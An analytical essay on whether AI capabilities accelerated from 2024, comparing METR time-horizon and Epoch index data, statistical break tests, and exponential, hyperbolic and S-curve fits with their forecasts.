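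When the date is unknown, analysts calculate F for every permissible date and keep the largest value, an approach that *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) traces to Quandt in 1960. The largest of many values will often be high by chance. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one 64 per cent of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 per cent. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) explains that taking a maximum gives the statistic a non-standard distribution, so it needs its own, higher threshold. Analysts also exclude dates close to either end of the record, because a segment with two or three points can have almost any slope. But this excludes the last few months, where people usually think they have seen the new curve.

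Another approach penalises each extra fitted number in a formula. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is n·ln(S/n) + k·ln n, where n is the number of data points, S is the sum of squared errors and k is the count of fitted numbers. A lower score is better. A bend adds two numbers, c and T, so with 20 models (n = 20) it lowers the BIC only if it cuts S by more than about 26 per cent.

The baseline period needs to be chosen as carefully as the break date. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had recently been improving its models almost twice as fast as before, but warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, a return to normal growth would look like an acceleration.

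### What climate researchers ran into

Climate researchers have also argued about whether global warming is speeding up. One team could not detect an acceleration in temperatures up to 2023. Another, with one more year of data, reported an acceleration with over 98 per cent confidence. In *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, Vera-Valdés (2026) tried to find out how much of the disagreement came from the statistical tests.

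Given enough data, a break test will provably find a break in a curve that bends smoothly, even though nothing happened on the date it picks. So a significant break in AI progress would be evidence against a constant growth rate, but it wouldn't distinguish a trend break from a hyperbola.

Temperature errors also persist, so a month above the trend tends to be followed by another. When Vera-Valdés allowed for this, the threshold for significance rose from the usual 1.96 to about 2.5. Results from AI models probably have a similar problem, because models released close together often share methods, so their results are not fully independent.

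Repeated testing was another problem. He tested for acceleration 432 times, using records ending in each month from 1990 to 2025. Relying on the first significant result would date the onset too early. A single test on the full record found acceleration in all five major temperature datasets, but after he corrected for repeated testing, his preferred curve showed it in only three. People who follow AI redraw the trend after every major release, and few of them correct for how many times they have done so.

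### How soon a speed-up would show

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and tested how quickly it could detect a change of pace. They simulated capability rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and then suddenly rising faster. A typical simulation covered ten years, with 600 models each taking a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. After discarding scores too close to zero or 100 per cent, they estimated capability from the remaining scores alone and fitted a bent line to the frontier models. They flagged an acceleration if the second slope was steep enough compared with the first.

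In simulations with moderate noise, a doubling of the pace became detectable within two to three months. It takes that long because, by a rough calculation, the new line is only about 0.05 units above the old one after one month, which is the same size as the typical random error in the example. After three months the gap is 0.14 units, nearly three times the error. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection also took longer if only a quarter of the models sped up.

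However, the method raises many false alarms. In simulated worlds with no acceleration, it detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 14 to 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose the rate of progress really doubled in 20 of 100 periods, and the method never misses a real case. It would flag those 20 and about 30 of the other 80, so only two in five alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues call their detector "ad hoc" and recommend it for flagging cases to investigate. Because of the false alarms, the near-doubling it found in the real record in 2024 needs support from other evidence.

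Detection was also easier in the simulation than it would be in real data, because the simulation contained a single abrupt acceleration and the researchers were looking for exactly that. Epoch AI's companion post, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, notes that real accelerations may be more continuous.

### Independent measures and extra compute

Agreement between two measures is weak evidence if they have the same faults. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores account for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. But any two measures that rise over time will be closely correlated, even if they bend at different dates. And if Lewis is right, changes in the tests could have bent both curves in 2024.

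Records of ordinary work would be more independent evidence, because nobody designed the tasks as tests. So far they give little support to the steeper curves. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in OpenAI's internal data, the length of real research tasks that its systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

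To separate a new curve from a bigger budget, one has to know how much capability extra compute buys. Ho and colleagues use the formula

C = k·ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k by comparing small and large models within Meta's Llama families, whose members share a training method, and obtained about 0.17. If compute grows fourfold a year, it therefore adds about 0.23 units. They estimate that better algorithms add another 0.30, and the total is close to the 0.55 units a year that they measured.

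If the pace doubled to 1.1 units a year while algorithms improved no faster than before, training compute would have to grow about 120-fold a year. That requirement ranges from about 70-fold to over 300-fold, depending on which of the three Llama families is used to estimate k. Even the lowest figure is far beyond what any company could sustain, so on this formula a lasting doubling could not come from larger training runs alone.

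It could still come from spending that F leaves out, such as compute for experiments or for longer reasoning. The catch-up in spending on reinforcement learning could also produce a temporary spurt. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that this spurt will end in 2026 or 2027. Several fast models in a row before then would be weak evidence of a lasting change. Models trained after the catch-up ends will be a better test.

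### Predicting later results

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, predict later results. It fits each curve to the early part of the record, measures the error on later models, adds one more model to the fit and repeats. The main criterion, chosen beforehand, is the error over the next six months. Several releases close together can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI repeats the comparison with values filled in for every day between releases. It also drops each result in turn to check whether a different curve then predicts best.

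This test is much harder to pass than an ordinary test of fit, but the analysts still chose their curves after seeing the whole record. One of the eight curves gives reasoning models a separate line, which hardly anyone would have proposed at the start of 2024. A forecast published in advance is better evidence. METR's original report on time horizons said that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calls this speculative, because it rested on six data points, but says that METR's January 2026 update confirmed it. The update is good but imperfect evidence, because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

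### Shrinking doubling times

It takes several successive doublings to establish that doubling times keep shrinking.

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes a different test: a positive third derivative, or "jolt", which means that acceleration is increasing. An ordinary exponential also passes this test, because the third derivative of exp(rt) is r³·exp(rt), which is positive whenever the quantity is growing. Orban acknowledges that a positive jolt does not guarantee shrinking doubling times. His paper also defines a ratio, C′′′C/(C′C′′), that would be more useful because it equals 1 for every pure exponential and 3 for the simplest hyperbola.

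Noise is a serious problem for either version. The simplest estimate of a third derivative combines four neighbouring results in a way that multiplies their independent errors by about 4.5. Orban smooths the data first, then looks at the height, shape and duration of any peaks. In simulations, this method detected 95 per cent of jolts with a 5 per cent false alarm rate when noise was low, and 85 per cent with a 15 per cent false alarm rate when noise was high. Orban says the hypothesis still needs testing on real AI systems.

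A worked example gives a sense of how long the wait might be. Suppose that a time horizon of 16 hours grows either exponentially, doubling every four months, or along the hyperbola

h(t) = 16 × (11.54/(11.54 − t))²

where t is in months. Both begin at the same rate, about 17 per cent a month.

| Months | Exponential (hours) | Hyperbola (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 23 | 23 |
| 4 | 32 | 37.5 |
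| 6 | 45 | 69 |
| 8 | 64 | 170 |
| 10 | 91 | about 900 |

The hyperbola's first doubling takes 3.4 months, and the next three take 2.4, 1.7 and 1.2 months. An exponential that doubles every three months stays within about 10 per cent of the hyperbola for the first half-year, so even measurements accurate to 10 per cent would have to continue past the second doubling to separate the two curves clearly.

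Actual measurements are much less accurate than that. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, a level at which METR cautions that its results are noisy. METR's 95 per cent interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Both curves' predictions for the first five months fall inside that interval.

If later intervals had the same proportions, a result of 170 hours at month eight would have a range of about 90 to 580 hours, which just excludes the exponential's 64. But a result of 64 hours would have a range of about 34 to 220, which includes the hyperbola's 170. Results from several models would reduce the uncertainty, especially if METR tested them on the same tasks, because some of the errors would then cancel.

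*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. Astra came out roughly half a year after Mythos Preview. For that date, the exponential gives 45 hours and the hyperbola gives 69. The reported result is closer to the exponential, but it is too rough to decide between the two, and METR had changed its tasks again by then.

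## Did AI capability start to rise faster in 2024?

AI capability has risen roughly twice as fast since 2024 as before, at least on the tests that cover several years of models. Three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined show this acceleration, and METR's time horizons now double every three to four months instead of every seven. The faster pace has lasted through about two years of new models, so one unusually strong release can't explain it. But most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

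### Three measures that bend and one that does not

Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison used the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two new indices. One combines several mathematics tests, from competition problems for school students to FrontierMath, whose problems can take experts days. The other uses WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

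On the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The speed-up appeared whether Epoch AI counted only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several other curves that steepen over time forecast nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

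Splitting the models by type doesn't give a single break date. In a separate analysis of its capabilities index, with data to December 2025, Epoch AI put the bend at April 2024. The best score rose about 90 per cent faster after that, at about 15 points a year. April is about five months before OpenAI previewed o1, but reasoning models could still be the cause, because a sudden jump can make a bend look earlier than it was. Suppose the index was rising by 8 points a year, then in September 2024 it jumped by 3 points and began to rise by 15 a year. The new line, extended backwards, would meet the old one in April, so fitting a bent line that doesn't allow for jumps would tend to put the bend around then.

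Using data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI reports that the index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. It has therefore kept its faster pace for two years without speeding up again.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such limits. Lewis saw the same result as a hint that other benchmarks exaggerate the acceleration. Too little data may also explain it. The WeirdML record includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break could easily go undetected.

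### From seven months to less than four

METR first published a doubling time in March 2025. It recalculated the trend in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, and the result depended heavily on the starting year. The table's last column converts each doubling time into annual growth.

| Published | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
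| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Frontier models, on a new set of tasks | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Starting the fit later leaves fewer models in it and gives more weight to the newest, whose time horizons are the least certain. In April 2026, Lee pointed out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real. METR's software correction in March matters less for the trend. Even if it lowered the newest horizons by 20 per cent and left those of early 2024 unchanged, it would remove only about a third of one of the eight doublings and raise the doubling time from 89 days to about 93.

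The last row comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal, citing The Information, gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, which is nearly twice the pace of the original trend but slower than the January estimate for models since 2024. METR had changed the tasks, so the difference from January is not good evidence of a slowdown. There is also no sign that the doubling time has kept shrinking.

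Models did worse on the update's judgment-heavy tasks. They fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of their designs for new AI tests useful. That is hard to reconcile with another report by Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The ratings imply that models are improving at this work too, but verbal grades can't show whether they are improving faster than before. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

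### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

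ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short. If these testers worked twice as fast as the people who timed the short tasks, a recorded climb from ten minutes to eight hours would really be a climb from ten minutes to sixteen hours. The doubling time would then be about 15 per cent shorter, and METR's chart would understate the growth. There are few measurements to check this against, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite.

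Another problem is that a task that takes a person twice as long is not always much harder for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. In this refit, tasks get hardly any harder for AI models as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the steepening in METR's chart could come from models passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

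The easy stretch might explain a bend in early 2024, but it can't explain the fast growth since then. By the figures Lee lists, the leading models' time horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024. The models crossed most of the easy stretch in those 21 months, and their horizon doubled about every six months. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, which reached 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months, even though the tasks were now getting harder at the normal rate. The lowest of METR's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, still gives a doubling time of under five months.

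### Why the pace changed

Developers trained models to reason before answering, put more computing power into reinforcement learning, and let models use more computing power on each task, all at about the same time. Epoch AI acknowledges that dividing models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups can't separate the effects of these changes.

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl attributed AI's gains in 2025 largely to better techniques rather than larger training runs. They reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, rose from about 5 to 25 per cent in under a year. They found such gains most striking where answers are easy to verify.

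The faster growth might still be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that it would end in 2026 or 2027, as spending on reinforcement learning caught up. If time horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years, instead of every seven months, they would be about ten times longer than under the old trend. Progress would then return to its old rate, but about two years ahead of that trend.

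A commenter on that post saw this pattern in the 80% time horizons. In the commenter's view, the horizons stagnated after GPT-4, rose rapidly as reinforcement learning grew, and returned to roughly their earlier slope after o3, though at a higher level. The commenter looked at models released up to February 2026, and some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the newest 50% horizons.

The predicted slowdown has not appeared so far. xAI had apparently completed the catch-up in reinforcement learning by July 2025, but more than a year later neither the capabilities index nor METR's trend had returned to its old rate. If the catch-up fully explained the speedup, some slowing should probably be visible by now. However, other companies may have caught up later, and new sources of progress may have replaced the catch-up.

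In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered possible causes of a recent acceleration. Claude Mythos was in line with the trend that began in 2024, according to an estimate for Epoch AI's index. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably includes more coding and agentic tasks, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were chance and an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that the model was about five times as large. A company can't repeat that increase every few months. Todd also considered whether models were learning general planning skills that carry over from short tasks to long ones, in which case the acceleration should continue.

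Another possible explanation is that developers aim their training at tasks a computer can check, which is consistent with the difference between the two versions of the index. Such tasks are also convenient for benchmarks, so measured progress could speed up more than overall progress. OpenAI's internal data on real research tasks, which Naam emphasises, are also consistent with this explanation. Even if it is correct, the gains in programming and mathematics are real.

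Ord attributes much of the benefit of reasoning models to higher spending per task. This effect is harder to isolate, because researchers would have to compare older and newer models at the same cost per task. WeirdML roughly approximates that comparison by limiting models to five attempts, and it shows no break. But the limit also makes the benchmark unlike the work developers train for, which could also explain the lack of a break.

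Revenue avoids some of these problems, since customers pay for more than checkable answers. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But combined revenue can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. If one company with $9 billion in revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and another with $1 billion grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up a growing share of the total. Todd describes much the same situation, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Anthropic's growth did jump to an annual rate of 81-fold in the first quarter of 2026, but Todd doubts there is enough computing power to sustain it.

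### Have discoveries sped up?

Benchmarks measure problems that somebody has already solved, so new results would be a better sign of broad progress. In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Cunningham and Rush (2026) looked for changes of slope in public records of such results. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the two researchers warn that mistakes probably remain. They chose January 2026 as the date when an effect might become visible.

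They found the sharpest rise in computer security. The table shows how many vulnerabilities, or security flaws, four software projects and companies disclosed.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) |

AI's share of the rise is uncertain. AI discovered at least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, but only 1.3 per cent of Microsoft's flaws carried any mark of AI involvement. The number of flaws in more serious categories generally rose less. In the first half of 2026, disclosed flaws rose by 45 per cent from the previous six months, while flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose by only 10 per cent. Attackers often exploit a flaw months after its disclosure, though, so this gap may narrow.

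Cunningham and Rush think mathematical discovery has probably accelerated, but they found it hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, although submission counts are a better measure of the volume of work than of its value. In 2026, AI helped settle three questions from well-known lists of open problems. One was the Jacobian conjecture, to which a mathematician working with Claude found a counterexample. Solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős also became more frequent in 2026. An earlier increase began in 2024, but Cunningham and Rush could not explain it, and the solution dates are unreliable.

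Seven records of algorithmic progress show no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, tested on fixed hardware, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 with no sign of speeding up. AI accounts for a modest share of the progress in public contests to train a small language model or an image classifier as quickly as possible.

That result doesn't fit well with the idea that checkable tasks explain everything, since it is easy to check whether a program runs faster. Cunningham and Rush call it a puzzle. One possible reason is that companies are spending heavily on using AI to find security flaws. Another is that AI companies have good reason not to publish algorithms that make their own training cheaper. AI may also be less suited to some problems than to others.

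Even the security and mathematics records are weak evidence about 2024, because most of the rise came in 2026. A slight improvement may take a model from finding no subtle flaws to finding dozens, so the number of discoveries can rise sharply when models pass some threshold, even if they have been improving at a constant rate.

### A trend break, so far

The evidence supports a trend break in programming and mathematics, which is the most modest of the three claims about a new curve. Several models in a row have kept up the faster pace, and larger training runs alone can't explain it. For work that requires judgment, there is no long earlier record to compare with recent results.

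A new S-curve is a plausible explanation for the break. Epoch AI's separate line for reasoning models, with its initial jump and steeper slope, looks like the early part of one. But the curve hasn't visibly started to level off, so nobody can tell from these data how far it will rise. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that four differently shaped curves fit METR's results equally well but give very different forecasts.

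The evidence does not support the strongest claim, that feedback keeps raising the growth rate. That would require at least one further acceleration after 2024, and neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's doubling times show one. According to Zvi, METR's study of Anthropic does report one, from October 2025 onwards. However, Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

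## Do the data fit a hyperbola better than an exponential or an S-curve?

Hyperbolas, exponentials and S-curves have each fit METR's time horizons best in at least one published comparison. Much of the disagreement comes from how analysts measured error. When they measure it the same way for every curve, an exponential fits better than a simple hyperbola. Several gentler curves fit about as well as the exponential but give very different forecasts.

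### Hours or logarithms

After METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, an online post fitted this formula to the time horizons:

H = A/(T − t)^q

H is the time horizon, t is the date and T is the date at which H becomes infinite. The exponent q, which equals 1/ε in the earlier notation, is 1 for the simplest hyperbola, and a larger q means weaker feedback. With q = 1, the squared error was a third of the exponential's, and the fitted horizon became infinite in November 2025. That date moved to May 2026 with q = 2 and to November 2026 with q = 3.

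A reader who checked the code found that the comparison was unfair. The post had fitted the hyperbola to the raw time horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the raw values. When the reader fitted both curves to the raw values, the exponential had an error of 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. Fitting both to logarithms favoured the exponential by much more. The post's author agreed and added a correction.

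Suppose a curve predicts a horizon of 2 minutes for an older model whose actual horizon is 1 minute, and 200 minutes for a newer model whose actual horizon is 100. The squared errors in minutes are 1 and 10,000, so the older model has almost no effect on a fit to the raw values. On a logarithmic scale the two errors are equal, because each prediction is off by a factor of two. A curve fitted to logarithms can therefore miss the newest models by many minutes, and it will usually have a larger squared error in minutes than a curve fitted in minutes.

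Logarithms are the better choice here because the uncertainty in a time horizon is roughly proportional to its size. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, whereas an error of even one hour would be 15 times GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes.

The post's own results also pointed towards an exponential. The error kept falling as q rose, up to q = 40. H grows at the rate q/(T − t), so increasing q and T − t in proportion keeps the present growth rate the same but brings the curve closer to an exponential. In the post, each extra unit of q delayed the infinity by about six months. At that pace, q = 40 would put it in the mid-2040s. The author had ruled out values above 3, partly because similar exponents in physics are usually close to 1. That limit produced the three early dates, which have all now passed. The last was 15 November 2026, five days before Kinniment and colleagues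 published METR's latest update, in which time horizons were growing fast but still finite.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that an exponential fits much better than a hyperbola or a straight line for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. METR considers a logistic curve a poor choice while growth shows no sign of slowing, because small changes in the data can then move the estimated ceiling enormously.

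### An S-curve past its midpoint

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth was already slowing. They also fitted their two-part formula, which multiplies base ability by a reasoning term, using several different curves for the parts.

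| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part formula with S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part formula with flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Two-part formula with exponentials | 2,875 |

The top of this table has the same flaw as the retracted hyperbola. Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve to raw horizons, METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of horizons, and the table shows how both score on raw horizons. If the unit is minutes, the S-curve's typical error is about five minutes, which is small compared with GPT-5's horizon but longer than GPT-4's. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They add that their curves have more adjustable numbers than METR's and that they scored every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

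Later models provide a better test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that fitted it closely could not have a ceiling much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came next, with a horizon that The Decoder reported as 4 hours 49 minutes. METR had published that figure on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint.

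One noisy result slightly above a ceiling is weak evidence against it, but the next models exceeded it by much more. On METR's newer set of tasks, GPT-5 scores about three hours, which would raise the ceiling to six or seven hours. Lee lists Opus 4.6 at 12 hours on those tasks. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, and even the bottom of its interval, 8.5 hours, is above the raised ceiling.

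The two-part formula puts the fastest growth in base ability in November 2024 and the fastest growth in reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's old exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. METR's November update shows no flattening, though its new tasks make the comparison less direct. The formula's dates were wrong, but the idea behind it could still be right, since a new fit could put the reasoning curve's inflection point later.

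Progress was also faster than METR's old exponential implied. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's three hours, they would have been about five and a half hours in February 2026, less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon. The paper has since appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, with a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still includes the claim that the inflection point has already passed.

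Scott Alexander made fun of the forecast in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, ranking it first among expert forecasts that had a trend levelling off too soon, ahead of those for solar power installations and falling birth rates. He accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but points out that knowing this doesn't help anyone predict when. For a process nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *x*) chance of lasting at least *x* more. If the present trend in AI began in 2019, it has even odds of lasting another seven years and a 22 per cent chance of ending within two.

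The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says we should measure the trend's age from when it last changed shape. If that was in 2024, the trend is about two years old, and the chance of another change within two years is 50 per cent. The rule also doesn't indicate whether the next change will be a slowdown or a further acceleration. Alexander's broader demand is more useful. He wants anyone who predicts a plateau to explain what will cause it, for example by working out how long companies can keep building data centres at the present rate.

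### Four shapes, very different dates

Jonas Moss examined the problem more systematically in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. METR estimates the time horizons first and then the trend, but Moss estimated them together. He gave each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. He assumed that difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs, but also varies randomly between tasks of the same length. He used METR's results up to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

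He then tried four paths for ability over time. Because difficulty follows the logarithm of task length, a straight line in ability means exponential growth in time horizons. A quadratic path keeps accelerating, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating path levels off like an S-curve. All four fitted the data about equally well. The table gives Moss's average forecasts for when AI will complete half of all tasks of a given length, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. He chose a task length of 125 years because one well-known forecast uses it as the threshold for fully automated programming.

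| Path of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

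In nearly all of Moss's simulations, the saturating path levels off before it reaches one-month or 125-year tasks. The average forecasts from the other three paths differ by up to ten months for one-month tasks and by more than two and a half years for 125-year tasks. Moss acknowledges that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human time for each task as exactly known.

Moss also fitted a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The fit started from a range of plausible dates, called a prior, which the data could then narrow or shift. The range hardly changed, so METR's results contained almost no information about when such an infinity might occur. Any date quoted from this fit would mainly reflect Moss's starting assumption.

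A commenter from METR objected that Moss had left out the early models, back to GPT-2 in 2019. The commenter expected a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the full record best. Moss added the early models, and the four paths still scored about the same. But the longer record has a visible kink, which is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. Moss thought two straight lines joined at a corner would look better by eye, but he did not test them. Epoch AI's separate line for reasoning models suggests that he was right.

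### Infinities that come from the method

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), a half-joking blog post, Cam Pedersen calculated a date for the singularity to the millisecond. The post fits the curve k/(T − t) + c to five series:

- scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- the number of tokens a dollar buys
- the intervals between major model releases
- the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot
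- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI

When Pedersen searched for the single date T that best fit all five series, the answer was always the last date in the search range. The hyperbola gets straighter as T moves further away, and a nearly straight line fits most of these series well, so extending the range would have produced a later T. Only the count of papers had its own best date, in 2034. Pedersen concluded that the machines were improving steadily while people's excitement about them was growing hyperbolically.

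Even the result for papers is weaker than it looks, because the method never compares the hyperbola with an exponential. For example, the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 is an exponential that doubles every year. The best-fitting curve of Pedersen's form accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in these numbers, but it becomes infinite about 19 months after the last one. It predicts just over 50 for the next year, when the true value is 32. A finite best-fitting date therefore shows only that a series curves upward, as every exponential does.

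Three of the other series could hardly have pointed to an infinity. MMLU scores and Copilot's share can't exceed 100 per cent, and the Copilot series had only two data points. Pedersen had already taken the logarithm of tokens per dollar, so a straight line in that series means exponential growth.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes a more serious case for a hyperbola, but does so by changing the measure. People also fail more often on longer tasks. The post therefore defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which its fitted success curve crosses the one for METR's human testers. Below that length the model is more reliable than the testers, and above it they are more reliable. For GPT-5 the two curves cross at about four and a half hours. If each curve is a straight line, α + β·log t, on the log-odds scale, they cross where

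log t = (α_model − α_human)/(β_human − β_model)

The horizon here is infinite when the model's success falls off no faster with task length than people's does, because the denominator is then zero. The post compares the exponential and the hyperbola using Akaike weights, which divide 100 per cent of the support between competing curves after a penalty for extra parameters. On METR's usual 50% horizon, the two are nearly tied, with 55 per cent for the exponential and 45 for the hyperbola. On the new measure, the hyperbola gets 99 per cent. The weights depend a lot on which models are included, according to the post, which leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

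The result for the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, showed how fragile the new measure is. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 440 minutes by this definition, but Opus 4.5 had one of 444 billion minutes, more than 800,000 years, because its slope of −0.40 almost matched the human slope of −0.38. METR's fitted curve puts its testers' success rate on 16-hour tasks at 22 per cent, and METR thinks they had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If their true rate were 50 per cent, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 36 minutes, slightly less than its predecessor's. The post's author cautions against taking the huge figure literally. A hyperbola suits this measure because the formula divides by the gap between the AI and human slopes, which is closing, and this would happen even if AI contributed nothing to its own improvement.

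### Which curves remain

Linear growth is one of the few shapes that clearly don't fit the data. A straight line through the time horizons of o1 and GPT-5 would have reached less than five hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.

A strongly curved hyperbola does not fit the data either. Time horizons rose from 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024 to the roughly 40 hours that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is nearly six doublings. On a hyperbola with q = 2, the doubling time would have fallen to about an eighth of its starting value over those doublings. Instead, horizons doubled about every three and a half months up to Opus 4.6 and about every four months after that. Changes in METR's tasks make these figures rough, but they are unlikely to hide an eightfold fall.

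They could easily hide a weaker one. With q = 10, the doubling time would have fallen by only about a third. If horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months on such a curve, they would become infinite in a little over four years. So far, an exponential that became steeper in 2024 or an S-curve with a ceiling far above 40 hours would look much the same.

One striking new result can't settle which curve fits best. When METR published its figure for Mythos Preview in May 2026, many people on social media took it as a sign that AI was taking off. Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 per cent success is a low bar and that the model was close to the trend on Epoch's broader index.

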